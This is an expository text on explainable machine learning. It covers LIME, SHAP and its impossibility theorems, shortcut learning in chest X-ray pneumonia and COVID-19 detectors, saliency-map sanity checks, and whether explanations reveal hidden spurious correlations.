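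Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, sled dogs that look much like wolves. They used only 20 photographs, which they picked so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression whose inputs came from an early layer of Inception, Google's image-recognition network. On 60 more photographs, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour or pose.

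Twenty-seven graduate students, who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning, then looked at ten of the classifier's predictions. Eight were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Next, they saw the same photographs with LIME explanations, which show the parts of a picture that count most towards the prediction. The explanation for the misclassified husky showed the snow. The students then answered the same questions again.

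| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a feature it might use | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Three evaluators judged independently whether each student had named snow or the background, and the majority decided.

If the classifier's flaw caused the fall in trust, the students' distrust was warranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense. The explanations probably did convey the flaw, but the experiment had no control group that looked at the ten photographs twice without explanations. The students also didn't see a sound classifier, so the experiment can't show whether explanations would also have reduced trust in a good model. The flaw was easy to notice because snow is easy to see, and 12 students had suspected it without any explanation.

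### How LIME works

To explain a prediction, LIME goes through five steps:

1. It divides the input into pieces that a person can recognise, such as the words of a text or patches of similar neighbouring pixels in a photograph.
2. It makes thousands of altered copies, each with a random selection of pieces removed. In a photograph, it turns the removed patches grey.
3. It runs the model on every copy and records the outputs.
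4. It gives each copy a weight, which is larger the more closely the copy resembles the original.
5. It fits a weighted sum of at most K pieces to the outputs, so that errors on the closest copies count most. The coefficients of this sum are the explanation.

In symbols, LIME looks for

ξ(x) = argmin over g ∈ G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ]

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

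Here x is the original input, f is the model, and f(x) is the probability it gives to the class in question. Each z is an altered copy of x, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which pieces z keeps. G is the set of candidate explanations, in this case weighted sums, and g is one of them. D(x, z) is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ controls how quickly the weight πₓ(z) falls with distance. L is the weighted sum of squared errors over all copies, which measures how badly g matches the model near x. Ω(g) penalises complexity and is zero if g uses at most K pieces and infinite if it uses more. The explanation ξ(x) is the g with the lowest L + Ω(g).

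Trying every possible set of K pieces would take too long, so LIME selects K pieces with the lasso, a regression method that sets the coefficients of unhelpful features to zero. It then refits the coefficients of the selected pieces by least squares.

Suppose that a photograph has only two patches, snow and fur. The model gives "wolf" a probability of 0.9 for the whole picture, 0.8 for the snow alone, 0.55 for the fur alone and 0.5 when both patches are grey. If each missing patch halves a copy's weight, the best fit is

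g = 0.478 + 0.333 × snow + 0.083 × fur

where each patch counts as 1 if it is visible and 0 if it is grey. Snow matters four times as much as fur. For the whole picture the sum comes to 0.894, slightly below the model's 0.9. A smaller σ would move the two scores towards 0.35 and 0.10, which are the drops in probability when someone greys out one patch of the complete picture. The choice of σ therefore affects the explanation, and users rarely know what it was.

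Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that LIME has other limits. If a model classifies photographs as "retro" because of their sepia tint, no selection of image patches can express that reason. A model may also behave so irregularly near the input that no weighted sum fits it, though LIME can measure the fit and report a poor one to the user.

To test faithfulness, they used LIME to explain readable models that relied on at most ten words for any prediction, and it recovered more than 90% of those words. LIME did much worse on Bin Tareaf and colleagues' heart-attack model, perhaps because answers to a health survey overlap, so changing only one may describe a person who could not exist. Deleting a word from a text doesn't create the same problem.

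### Choosing and repairing a text classifier

The husky classifier was artificial, but Ribeiro and colleagues also found a real fault in a standard collection of messages from online discussion groups. A classifier that sorted them into "Christianity" and "atheism" was right on 94% of held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism.

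The researchers trained a second classifier after removing many of these words by hand. They also collected 819 web pages for each class to test how well the two classifiers worked outside the original dataset.

| Classifier | Accuracy on held-out messages | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone choosing by held-out accuracy would have picked the worse classifier. The researchers then asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, which classifier would do better in the real world. The workers knew something about religion but were not machine learning experts. They saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six messages, with six words in each explanation. The researchers tested each method of producing explanations with 100 workers, and the workers were good at picking the better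 classifier with every method. They did best with LIME when an algorithm had chosen the six messages to cover as many important words as possible.

In another experiment, workers repaired the original classifier. Ten of them each looked at ten explanations and marked words to remove, and the researchers retrained the classifier once for each worker. Five new workers then repeated the process on each of those ten classifiers, and five more on each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose, although no worker had seen those pages. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. The workers largely agreed on which words to remove, and of about 200 words removed, 174 were each chosen by at least half of the workers.

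As with pneumonia, testing on held-out data could not reveal the fault, but the repair was much easier. The header words have nothing to do with religion, so deleting them, unlike deleting the asthma term, loses nothing of value. Anyone could also use a second dataset to measure how much the header words hurt the classifier and how much deleting them helped, without needing an explanation.

### Shapley values

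LIME's weights are a matter of judgement. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, replaced them with a rule from game theory. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley had worked out in 1953 how to divide a team's winnings when each player's contribution depends on who else is playing. In SHAP, short for SHapley Additive exPlanations, the players are features. They divide the difference between the model's prediction and a baseline, which is its output when it knows none of the features. The share of feature i is

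φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where F is the set of all features and the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. |S| and |F| are the numbers of features in these sets, and v(S) is the model's output when it knows only the features in S. The second bracket is what feature i adds to S. The first is the proportion of all possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i. In other words, SHAP reveals the features one at a time, notes how much each changes the output, and averages over all orders.

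With two features there are only two orders. For the invented photograph they give:

| Order | Snow adds | Fur adds |
|---|---|---|
| Snow, then fur | 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.10 |
| Fur, then snow | 0.9 − 0.55 = 0.35 | 0.55 − 0.5 = 0.05 |
| Average | 0.325 | 0.075 |

The two scores add up to 0.4, the distance from the baseline of 0.5 to the prediction of 0.9. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They also require consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before in every combination, its score must not fall. A missing feature must score zero. They proved that among explanations that add up scores for features, only Shapley values have all three properties.

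They also showed that LIME can compute Shapley values if it weights the altered copies differently. For M features, a copy that keeps k of them gets the weight

π = (M − 1) / [ C(M, k) · k · (M − k) ]

where C(M, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of M. LIME gives most weight to copies that keep nearly everything, while this formula gives equally large weights to copies that keep almost nothing. The weights for the complete and the empty copy are infinite, which forces the scores to add up exactly. This version, KernelSHAP, works for any model.

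The three properties that single out SHAP in the proof may not match what a user wants to know. Lundberg and Lee gave 30 volunteers a made-up sickness score, which is 5 for a patient with only a fever or only a cough, 2 for a patient with both, and 0 for a patient with neither. When they asked how much credit each symptom deserved in a patient with both, the most common answer was one point each, which agrees with SHAP. Yet curing the fever would raise this patient's score from 2 to 5, so a positive SHAP value does not mean that the output would fall without the feature.

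### What replaces a missing feature

Most models cannot run with part of their input missing, so a program that computes v(S) must replace the missing features with something. SHAP usually takes values from a set of reference cases, and the explanation depends on which cases are used. If the reference photographs for the invented picture all show snow, replacing its snow with theirs changes nothing. The model gives 0.9 with this animal's fur and 0.8 with another's, so snow scores 0 and fur scores 0.1. This explanation is as correct as the one that gave snow 0.325, but it compares the picture with other snowy pictures instead of a blank one. Someone who didn't know this might conclude that the classifier ignores snow. Grey patches cause a similar problem with the husky classifier, which reacted to any light background and might respond to pale grey as it does to snow.

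In tables of data, a program that fills in missing values without regard to the known ones may create impossible people, such as a pensioner aged 20. It can instead draw on cases that resemble the person on the known features, but then a feature the model ignores may receive credit because it correlates with one the model uses. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two approaches agree only when the features are independent. They want researchers to report such choices with every attribution.

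In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) compared eight versions of SHAP that differ only in how they fill in missing features. They showed the explanations to 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who reviewed 3,735 cases. Filling in zeros cut by 43% the odds that a reviewer would call an explanation clear, while drawing each missing value independently raised them by 52%. No version reliably improved the reviewers' accuracy, though several made them more confident.

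The number of feature sets doubles with each new feature and passes a million at 20 features, so most programs examine only a sample, which adds random error. Lundberg, Erion and colleagues found a fast way to compute exact Shapley values for models built from decision trees, such as random forests, in *Explainable AI for Trees* (2019). Exact values remain difficult to compute for neural networks, but *Verified SHAP* (2026) presents a method that gives provable bounds on them.

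To measure the random error in LIME and KernelSHAP explanations, Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, repeatedly explained the same income predictions for 120 people in US census data. LIME's scores were 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent than KernelSHAP's, but the two methods did not use equal amounts of computation. LIME ran the model on 5,000 altered copies per explanation, while KernelSHAP examined 1,500 feature sets and filled in each from 40 reference people. Patel then replaced each person's exact age with the midpoint of an age band. This rarely changed the predicted class, but KernelSHAP's score for age moved by more than random error in all six versions of the test, and LIME's in only two. The ranking of features hardly changed. Users can therefore trust the order of SHAP scores more than their exact size, at least on data like these.

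### From single predictions to the whole model

Nobody has time to read an explanation for every prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues' answer was submodular pick, the algorithm that chose the messages for their workers. It begins with a table that has a row for each case and a column for each feature, and enters the size of the feature's LIME score in each cell. The importance of feature j is the square root of its column total, so features that explain many cases rank high:

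Iⱼ = √( Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ| )

A set of explanations covers a feature if the feature appears in at least one of them, and the set's value is the total importance of the features it covers. The algorithm builds the set one explanation at a time, always adding the one that raises the set's value most, until the set has as many explanations as the user is willing to read. Finding the best possible set is too slow in general, but this method always achieves at least 63% of the best value.

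The method selects varied examples, but it ignores the sign of a score. For example, a bank's model might add 10 points for feature A in the north and subtract 10 in the south. Once the user has seen a northerner with A, the algorithm counts A as covered, so having A no longer makes a southerner more likely to be selected.

With SHAP, analysts usually average the absolute scores over many cases and rank the features. According to *φ-Table* (2025), this remains the common format, although it omits the direction of the effects and how certain or stable they are. Averaging also hides large effects that are rare. Suppose that one blood test adds 2 to the log-odds of death for 1% of patients and nothing for the rest, while another adds 0.05 for everyone. The averages are 0.02 and 0.05, so the first test ranks lower, despite its much larger effect on a few patients. Lundberg and colleagues avoided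 this by keeping the individual scores. In the records of 14,407 Americans, they found several risk factors for death that were rare but had large effects.

Some analysts go further and drop features whose average score is close to zero. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) proved that this can go wrong even when the score is exactly zero in every case. In their example, two features always lie on a ring when plotted against each other. SHAP mixes features from different cases, so it also runs the model on points off the ring, where no real case lies. The model clearly depends on one of the features, but the researchers chose its outputs at those points to cancel that feature's score everywhere on the ring. An ordinary model is unlikely to do this by accident. If the analyst first shuffles each column separately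 and averages the scores over the shuffled cases, a low average does mean the feature is safe to drop. A dishonest developer can exploit the same weakness to make a biased model's LIME and SHAP explanations look innocent, as Patel notes.

### When explanations conflict

Since LIME, SHAP and similar methods make different choices, they often give different explanations of the same prediction. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Almost always, 22 of them applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods conflict. One described a loan refusal in which bankruptcy counted in favour of the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. To compare explanations, the data scientists looked at which features ranked highest, in what order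 and with what sign. Hardly any compared the scores themselves, which are on different scales.

The researchers turned these answers into six measures. The simplest is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Stricter ones also require the shared features to have the same rank, the same sign or both. The researchers then compared LIME, KernelSHAP and four methods that use gradients, the rates at which the output changes with each input.

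On COMPAS data with seven features, the methods' top-five lists overlapped fairly well, but this is weak evidence of agreement because two random lists of five features out of seven would share 71% on average. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the two feature rankings were negatively correlated for some defendants. The methods disagreed more on news articles, where each word is a feature. Most pairs placed fewer than 10% of the top 11 words at the same rank.

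On photographs, agreement between methods varied. LIME and KernelSHAP shared 95% of their top features when both used patches, as in the husky experiment. But Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient methods that score every pixel separately, had a rank correlation of 0.001. Much of the disagreement seems to come from the number of features and how finely they divide the input, so explanations that use patches may be less affected. Agreement does not prove faithfulness, though, since LIME and KernelSHAP both remove patches and could share the same errors.

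In another study, 25 researchers and engineers saw pairs of conflicting explanations and said which they would rely on. They chose KernelSHAP in 67% of the conflicts that included it, and Gradient × Input in 7%. A third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or publication date, and another third were that one explanation better matched their intuition. Of the 14 participants who had encountered such conflicts in their own work, half used a personal rule of thumb and five had no way to resolve them. Only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful.

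Choosing between explanations by intuition is risky when the aim is to find faults. Most people expect a classifier to recognise a wolf by its fur and face. If one explanation of the husky classifier had highlighted the fur and another the snow, a user who picked the more plausible one would have chosen the fur and missed the classifier's reliance on snow.

Explanation methods still disagree. On credit data, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (2026) reports that LIME and SHAP shared eight of their ten most important features, but home ownership ranked first for LIME and eleventh for SHAP. Sarpong and Commey argue that many such conflicts arise because the methods answer different questions. Similarly, snow in the invented photograph scores 0.325, 0.333 or 0.35 depending on how much weight the altered copies get, and each score is correct for its weighting. An engineer who has to act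 on an explanation still needs to know which question she wants answered.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) shows that methods that are complete and linear cannot answer some questions. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and the average output over the reference cases. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties, which many users regard as a mark of quality.

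The properties make the scores unreliable for predicting what would happen if a feature changed. Suppose a lender's model uses only income and gives an applicant a 0.6 probability of approval, while the average over the reference applicants is 0.5. Completeness then fixes the score for income at 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1. The score would be the same whether the probability rises or falls with income near the applicant's own, so she can't use it to learn whether earning more would help.

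The main theorem generalises this. A user sees a feature's score and must decide between two hypotheses about the model's behaviour near the input, for example that the output rises with the feature or that it falls. Specificity is the probability that she correctly accepts the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity the probability that she correctly accepts the second, each in the worst case over all models that fit. For every complete and linear method,

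specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin flip also reaches 1. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and changes its outputs on reference cases further away to give the feature any chosen score. This only requires that the model can be flexible enough, as neural networks generally are, and that some reference cases lie outside the neighbourhood of the input.

A worst case may never occur in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments on five tabular and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each dataset and used the scores to judge whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. In almost every case, SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. LIME and plain gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets. No method beat guessing by much on images, but each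 feature was a single pixel, so this result does not directly apply to patches of snow.

The theorem does not cover every case. For a linear model, a SHAP score is the feature's weight times its distance from the average, so anyone who knows that distance can recover the weight unless the distance is zero. For very small changes to the input, the gradient correctly measures how the output responds. The theorem does not apply to LIME, which is not complete, as the sum of 0.894 for the photograph shows, though LIME can fail in other ways. A user can also change the input and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs are enough to detect more than 90% of the cases in which a model reacts to small changes in any of ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark. This assumes a limit on how steeply the output can change.

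Testing the husky classifier would take far fewer runs. Once the students suspected that it relied on snow, someone could have pasted the same dogs onto grass and looked at the new predictions. An explanation is useful here because it gives people something to test, and the test works whether or not the explanation was faithful.

*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) describes models for which SHAP would not even suggest the right test, because the only relevant feature scores zero. Take a small invented model that outputs 1 whenever feature A is present. Without A, it outputs 2 if feature B is present and −2 if not. All four combinations are equally common, so the average output is 0.5. For a case with both features, the output is 1 because of A, and B makes no difference. But if SHAP reveals A first, A adds 0.5, and if it reveals B first, A subtracts 0.5. A's score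 is the average of the two, which is 0, while B scores 0.5.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of their importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. Equally good models may rely on different features, as Chang and colleagues' models of the Florida data did. If retraining produces a model that relies on different features, a faithful ranking has to change too. A ranking that stays the same must either leave the correlated features unranked or be wrong about at least one of the models.

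### Interactions and language models

Despite these results, Shapley values remain the de facto standard for feature attribution, according to Oliveira e Silva and colleagues and *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026). Much recent work tries to recover what a single score per feature leaves out. In the invented photograph, snow alone adds 0.30 to the baseline and fur alone adds 0.05, but together they add 0.40. SHAP splits the extra 0.05, which comes from the combination, equally between the two. In 2019, Lundberg and colleagues had already proposed reporting such interactions separately, which takes much more computation. For models that match pictures with captions, interactions can be the main thing to explain, because a word in the caption matters only in combination with the part of the picture it describes.

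*llmSHAP* (Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik, 2025) applies Shapley values to large language models by treating parts of the input as features and comparing the model's answers with and without them. But a language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so v(S) no longer has one fixed value. The paper shows that some of the guarantees of Shapley values then hold only for certain ways of computing them, and that users must trade speed against closeness to the exact values.

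## Chest X-ray models that recognised the hospital: robustness

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately used wolf photographs with snow in them. Hospitals create similar shortcuts by accident, because they differ in their equipment and in how ill their patients are. A model that relies on these differences does well until there is a distribution shift, which means that the data it is used on differs from its training data. A model is robust if it stays accurate despite the shift.

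Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured how well pneumonia detectors work outside the hospitals that supplied their training data. They collected 158,323 chest X-rays: 112,120 from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center, 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a hospital network in Indiana. They trained convolutional networks, which detect small visual patterns and combine them into larger ones, on NIH images, Mount Sinai images or both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. The table shows AUCs for patients the networks had not seen in training.

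| Training images | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The networks did significantly worse at outside hospitals in three of five comparisons. The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 of those X-rays showed pneumonia.

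The 0.931 is the most misleading number in the table. The network trained on both hospitals was hardly better at detecting pneumonia within either hospital than the networks trained on one. It scored so well on the pooled images because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays carried a pneumonia label and only 1.2% of NIH's did. In about three-quarters of the pairs that AUC compares, the patient with pneumonia comes from Mount Sinai and the one without it from NIH, so a network can rank them correctly by recognising the hospital. Zech and colleagues found that ranking patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861.

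To test whether networks exploit this, they drew five sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with pneumonia in 5% of patients overall. When both hospitals had the same pneumonia rate, the network scored 0.739 on the pooled images and 0.732 on those from Indiana. When they raised Mount Sinai's rate to 9.9% and cut NIH's to 0.1%, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Indiana had too few cases to be certain of the fall, but the improvement on the pooled images clearly did not extend to Indiana.

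The researchers also trained a network to identify the hospital an X-ray came from. It was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images and 95.6% of Indiana's. Another network sorted 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai into inpatient wards and emergency department without error. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), so even a pneumonia detector built for one hospital could use the department as a shortcut. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images had inverted colours. The researchers noticed these differences only when they looked through the images themselves.

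### How a heat map is made

Zech and colleagues also used heat maps, which colour the parts of an image that count most towards a network's output. The simplest kind is the saliency map, which Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, computed in three steps:

1. Run the image through the network and record the score S for the class of interest.
2. Work backwards through the layers to find the gradient of S with respect to each pixel's brightness.
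3. Drop the sign, and in a colour image keep the largest of the three colour values.

The value of the map at row i and column j is

Mᵢⱼ = max over colours c of |∂S / ∂Iᵢⱼ꜀|

where I is the image. For a weighted sum of pixels, these values are simply the sizes of the weights. For a neural network, they describe only very small changes to this particular image, and they often look like scattered dots.

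Grad-CAM gives smoother maps. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, start from the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. This layer holds a stack of coarse grids called feature maps, each of which records where in the image one pattern occurs. The method has four steps:

1. Run the image through the network and keep the feature maps, A¹, A² and so on.
2. For each feature map, compute the gradient of the class score y with respect to every cell, and average over the Z cells to get a weight: αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂y / ∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.
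3. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add them up, and set negative totals to zero: L = max(0, Σₖ αₖAᵏ).
4. Enlarge the result to the size of the image and lay it on top.

Suppose a pneumonia detector has two feature maps of four cells each. One responds to a metal token and has a 4 in the top right cell, and the other responds to cloudy lung and has a 3 in the bottom left. All other cells are zero. If the weights are 0.5 and 0.2, the heat map has 0.5 × 4 = 2 at the top right and 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 at the bottom left, so it is brightest at the token. A real heat map might have 14 × 14 cells and shows roughly where the evidence lies, but a bright corner could mean that the network uses the token, the text beside it or the darkness of the film.

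Zech and colleagues used an older version of the method, which works only on networks with a particular kind of final layer. On 100 NIH images, an average of 36 of the 49 cells per image were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. The corners were especially informative, because technicians put a metal token there to mark the patient's left or right side, and hospitals use different tokens.

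These heat maps explained the network that identified hospitals, not the one that detected pneumonia. They show which shortcuts were available, but the evidence that pneumonia detectors used them comes from the experiment with altered pneumonia rates. The test on outside data exposed the problem before any heat maps were made.

### COVID-19 detectors that relied on markers and shoulders

Two years later, several groups reported networks that could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such detectors to see what the networks had learned. They described the work in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, which *Nature Machine Intelligence* published in 2021 (Allen School, 2021).

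The first dataset was built in the usual way, by combining the NIH images, none of which showed COVID-19, with 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients from a collection that volunteers and researchers had assembled from journal figures and websites. Any difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The second dataset looked safer because all its images came from one region of Spain. It had 1,596 images from a COVID-19 collection and 96,270 from an older collection with no COVID-19 cases.

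The detectors did very well on held-out images from their own dataset, but those trained on the first dataset lost half their performance on the second. If performance means the part of the AUC above 0.5, a perfect detector that lost half would drop from an AUC of 1 to 0.75. Detectors trained on the Spanish images also did badly on the other dataset. DeGrave and colleagues then ruled out some less worrying explanations. Simpler networks had the same problem, and so did detectors tested only on patients in whom a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

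As in the pneumonia study, external testing revealed the fault first, and the researchers then used explanations to look for its cause. They drew saliency maps with Expected Gradients, which blends the image with reference images, in this case X-rays without COVID-19, in varying proportions. It computes the gradients for each blend, multiplies them by the difference between the image and the reference, and averages the results. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often also highlighted the letters that mark left and right, arrows from journal figures, the edges of the image and the shoulders.

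They also trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network edits images while another tries to tell the edited images from real ones. The editing network learned to make COVID-negative X-rays look positive, and positive ones look negative. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but also added and removed markers and altered the borders.

Expected Gradients is one of the methods that Bilodeau and colleagues later proved unreliable for predicting what happens when a feature changes. DeGrave and colleagues did not depend on it, because they also edited the images by hand. When they swapped the markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, the predicted odds of disease rose about a millionfold for the healthy patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the sick one. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image raised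 the odds about 700-fold. Both changes had far more effect than changes to nearly all of 1,000 randomly chosen patches of the same size. These figures come from single examples, but they show directly that the detectors responded to features unrelated to the disease.

### What an outside test can miss

Patients' shoulders were higher in the COVID-19 images of both datasets, so a detector that relied on shoulders could do well on either. Detectors may also be able to rely on a patient's sex or on whether the X-ray beam entered from the front or the back, because networks could detect both in images from new hospitals and either may correlate with COVID-19 in many places. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their detectors' performance came from real signs of the disease, and that developers should have to explain a medical model before anyone uses it on patients.

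Zech and colleagues described a shortcut that might work in every hospital. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a drain, which is easy to see on an X-ray. A network can learn to find the drain instead of the collapse, and will then miss patients who have just arrived and have no drain yet. Treatment has distorted the data, as it did for asthma, and adding data from more hospitals of the same kind would not help. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which one network had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without.

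That comparison can be made without a heat map, but only if someone thinks to check for drains. Inspecting the model can suggest that check, even when accuracy has not fallen anywhere. Inspection can't show how much accuracy the model will lose at the next hospital, which is what the hospital most needs to know. A detector whose heat maps all fall on the lungs might still fail there, for example because the network uses the sharpness of the lung image to infer which scanner was used.

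People can also look for shortcuts in the data before training a detector. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* uses networks that respond to one property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate patients with COVID-19 from those without, the property is a shortcut. The method found that sharpness and contrast were both shortcuts in COVIDx, a popular dataset compiled by computer scientists, but found neither shortcut in three datasets curated by medical professionals. It can only find shortcuts its designers thought to test for.

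### Maps that survived scrambled weights

Heat maps are useful for finding shortcuts only if they depend on what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed that some popular maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without using a trained network. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, redrawing the map after each step. In the other, they trained a network on images with shuffled labels, which it can memorise without learning anything about what the images show. If a map stays the same in either test, it can't be explaining what the network learned.

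| Method | How it works | Effect of random weights |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | As in the three steps above | Map changes |
| Grad-CAM | As in the four steps above | Map changes |
| Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input | Combine gradients with the pixel values | Outline remains visible, but positive and negative scores get mixed up |
| Guided Backpropagation | Gradient, with negative values set to zero at each layer on the way back | Map barely changes |
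| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by Guided Backpropagation | Map barely changes |

When a network was trained on shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as evidence, so a person who saw only that map might think the network was sound. This is worrying because the original Grad-CAM study reported that Guided Grad-CAM helped untrained people tell a stronger network from a weaker one.

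Critics replied that a map can fail these tests for other reasons. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) pointed out that a handwritten digit is the only thing in its image, so maps for a trained and an untrained network may both rightly highlight it. They built tasks in which the right answer depends on only part of the image. In one, each image showed two things side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the untrained one. The plain gradient also passed, so Yona and Greenfeld doubted that the tests can show which method is better.

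Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that the tests reward noise. A common measure of the similarity between two maps, A and B, includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two maps, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two maps of random dots have a covariance of about zero, so they count as very different and pass easily, although neither explains anything. Plain gradients are noisy, which helps them pass.

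Binder and colleagues also argued that a good map should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are randomised. The lower layers still don't respond to a smooth lake surface, so the lake should stay blank on the map. When they blurred parts of images and measured how the model's output changed, Guided Backpropagation predicted the change better than plain gradients did.

None of the critics defends a map that doesn't depend on the network. Binder and colleagues' point about lower layers explains less once every layer is random, and Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed even then. The tests seem useful for raising suspicion about a method on a particular task, but passing them is little evidence that a method is reliable, and they are a poor way to rank methods. Researchers still use them. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the weight test to a new image classifier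 with built-in explanations, and its maps changed considerably.

### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

DeGrave and colleagues knew something was wrong before they drew their maps, but an engineer with only one dataset gets no such warning. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would alert that engineer to a problem.

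Researchers planted shortcuts in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. Each shortcut was a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, and it appeared with only one class. To check that a network had learned the shortcut, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes. If the network then assigned more than 85% of those images to the shortcut's class, they counted it as faulty. For sound networks, the figure was less than 10%.

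The researchers compared four gradient-based heat maps on a similarity scale where 1 means identical and scores above 0.75 mean very similar. For faulty networks and hand X-rays with the tag, the maps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 against an ideal map that highlights only the tag. So the maps reveal a visible shortcut to someone who chooses images that contain it, but they did not reliably reveal the blur.

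The maps also gave false alarms. When networks that ignored the tag received tagged images, their maps still scored between 0.41 and 0.81 against the same ideal. An engineer who trusted these maps might have tried to repair a network that had nothing wrong with it.

An engineer who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at images without one. On these images, three of the four methods produced maps for faulty and sound networks that were only weakly similar, with scores between 0.32 and 0.42. Adebayo and colleagues nevertheless concluded that the maps would not alert her. She would normally have no sound network for comparison, and nothing in the faulty network's map points to a tag that isn't in the image. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations of faulty and sound networks, and argues that some methods may reveal unknown shortcuts. Its result suggests that the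 explanations contain useful information, but doesn't show whether a person with only one network could use it.

Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some received a warning about possible shortcuts. The study tested three types of explanation. SmoothGrad is a heat map that averages the gradients of several noisy copies of an image. TCAV measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user defines with examples. The third type is a list of the most influential training images. The table gives median answers.

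| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

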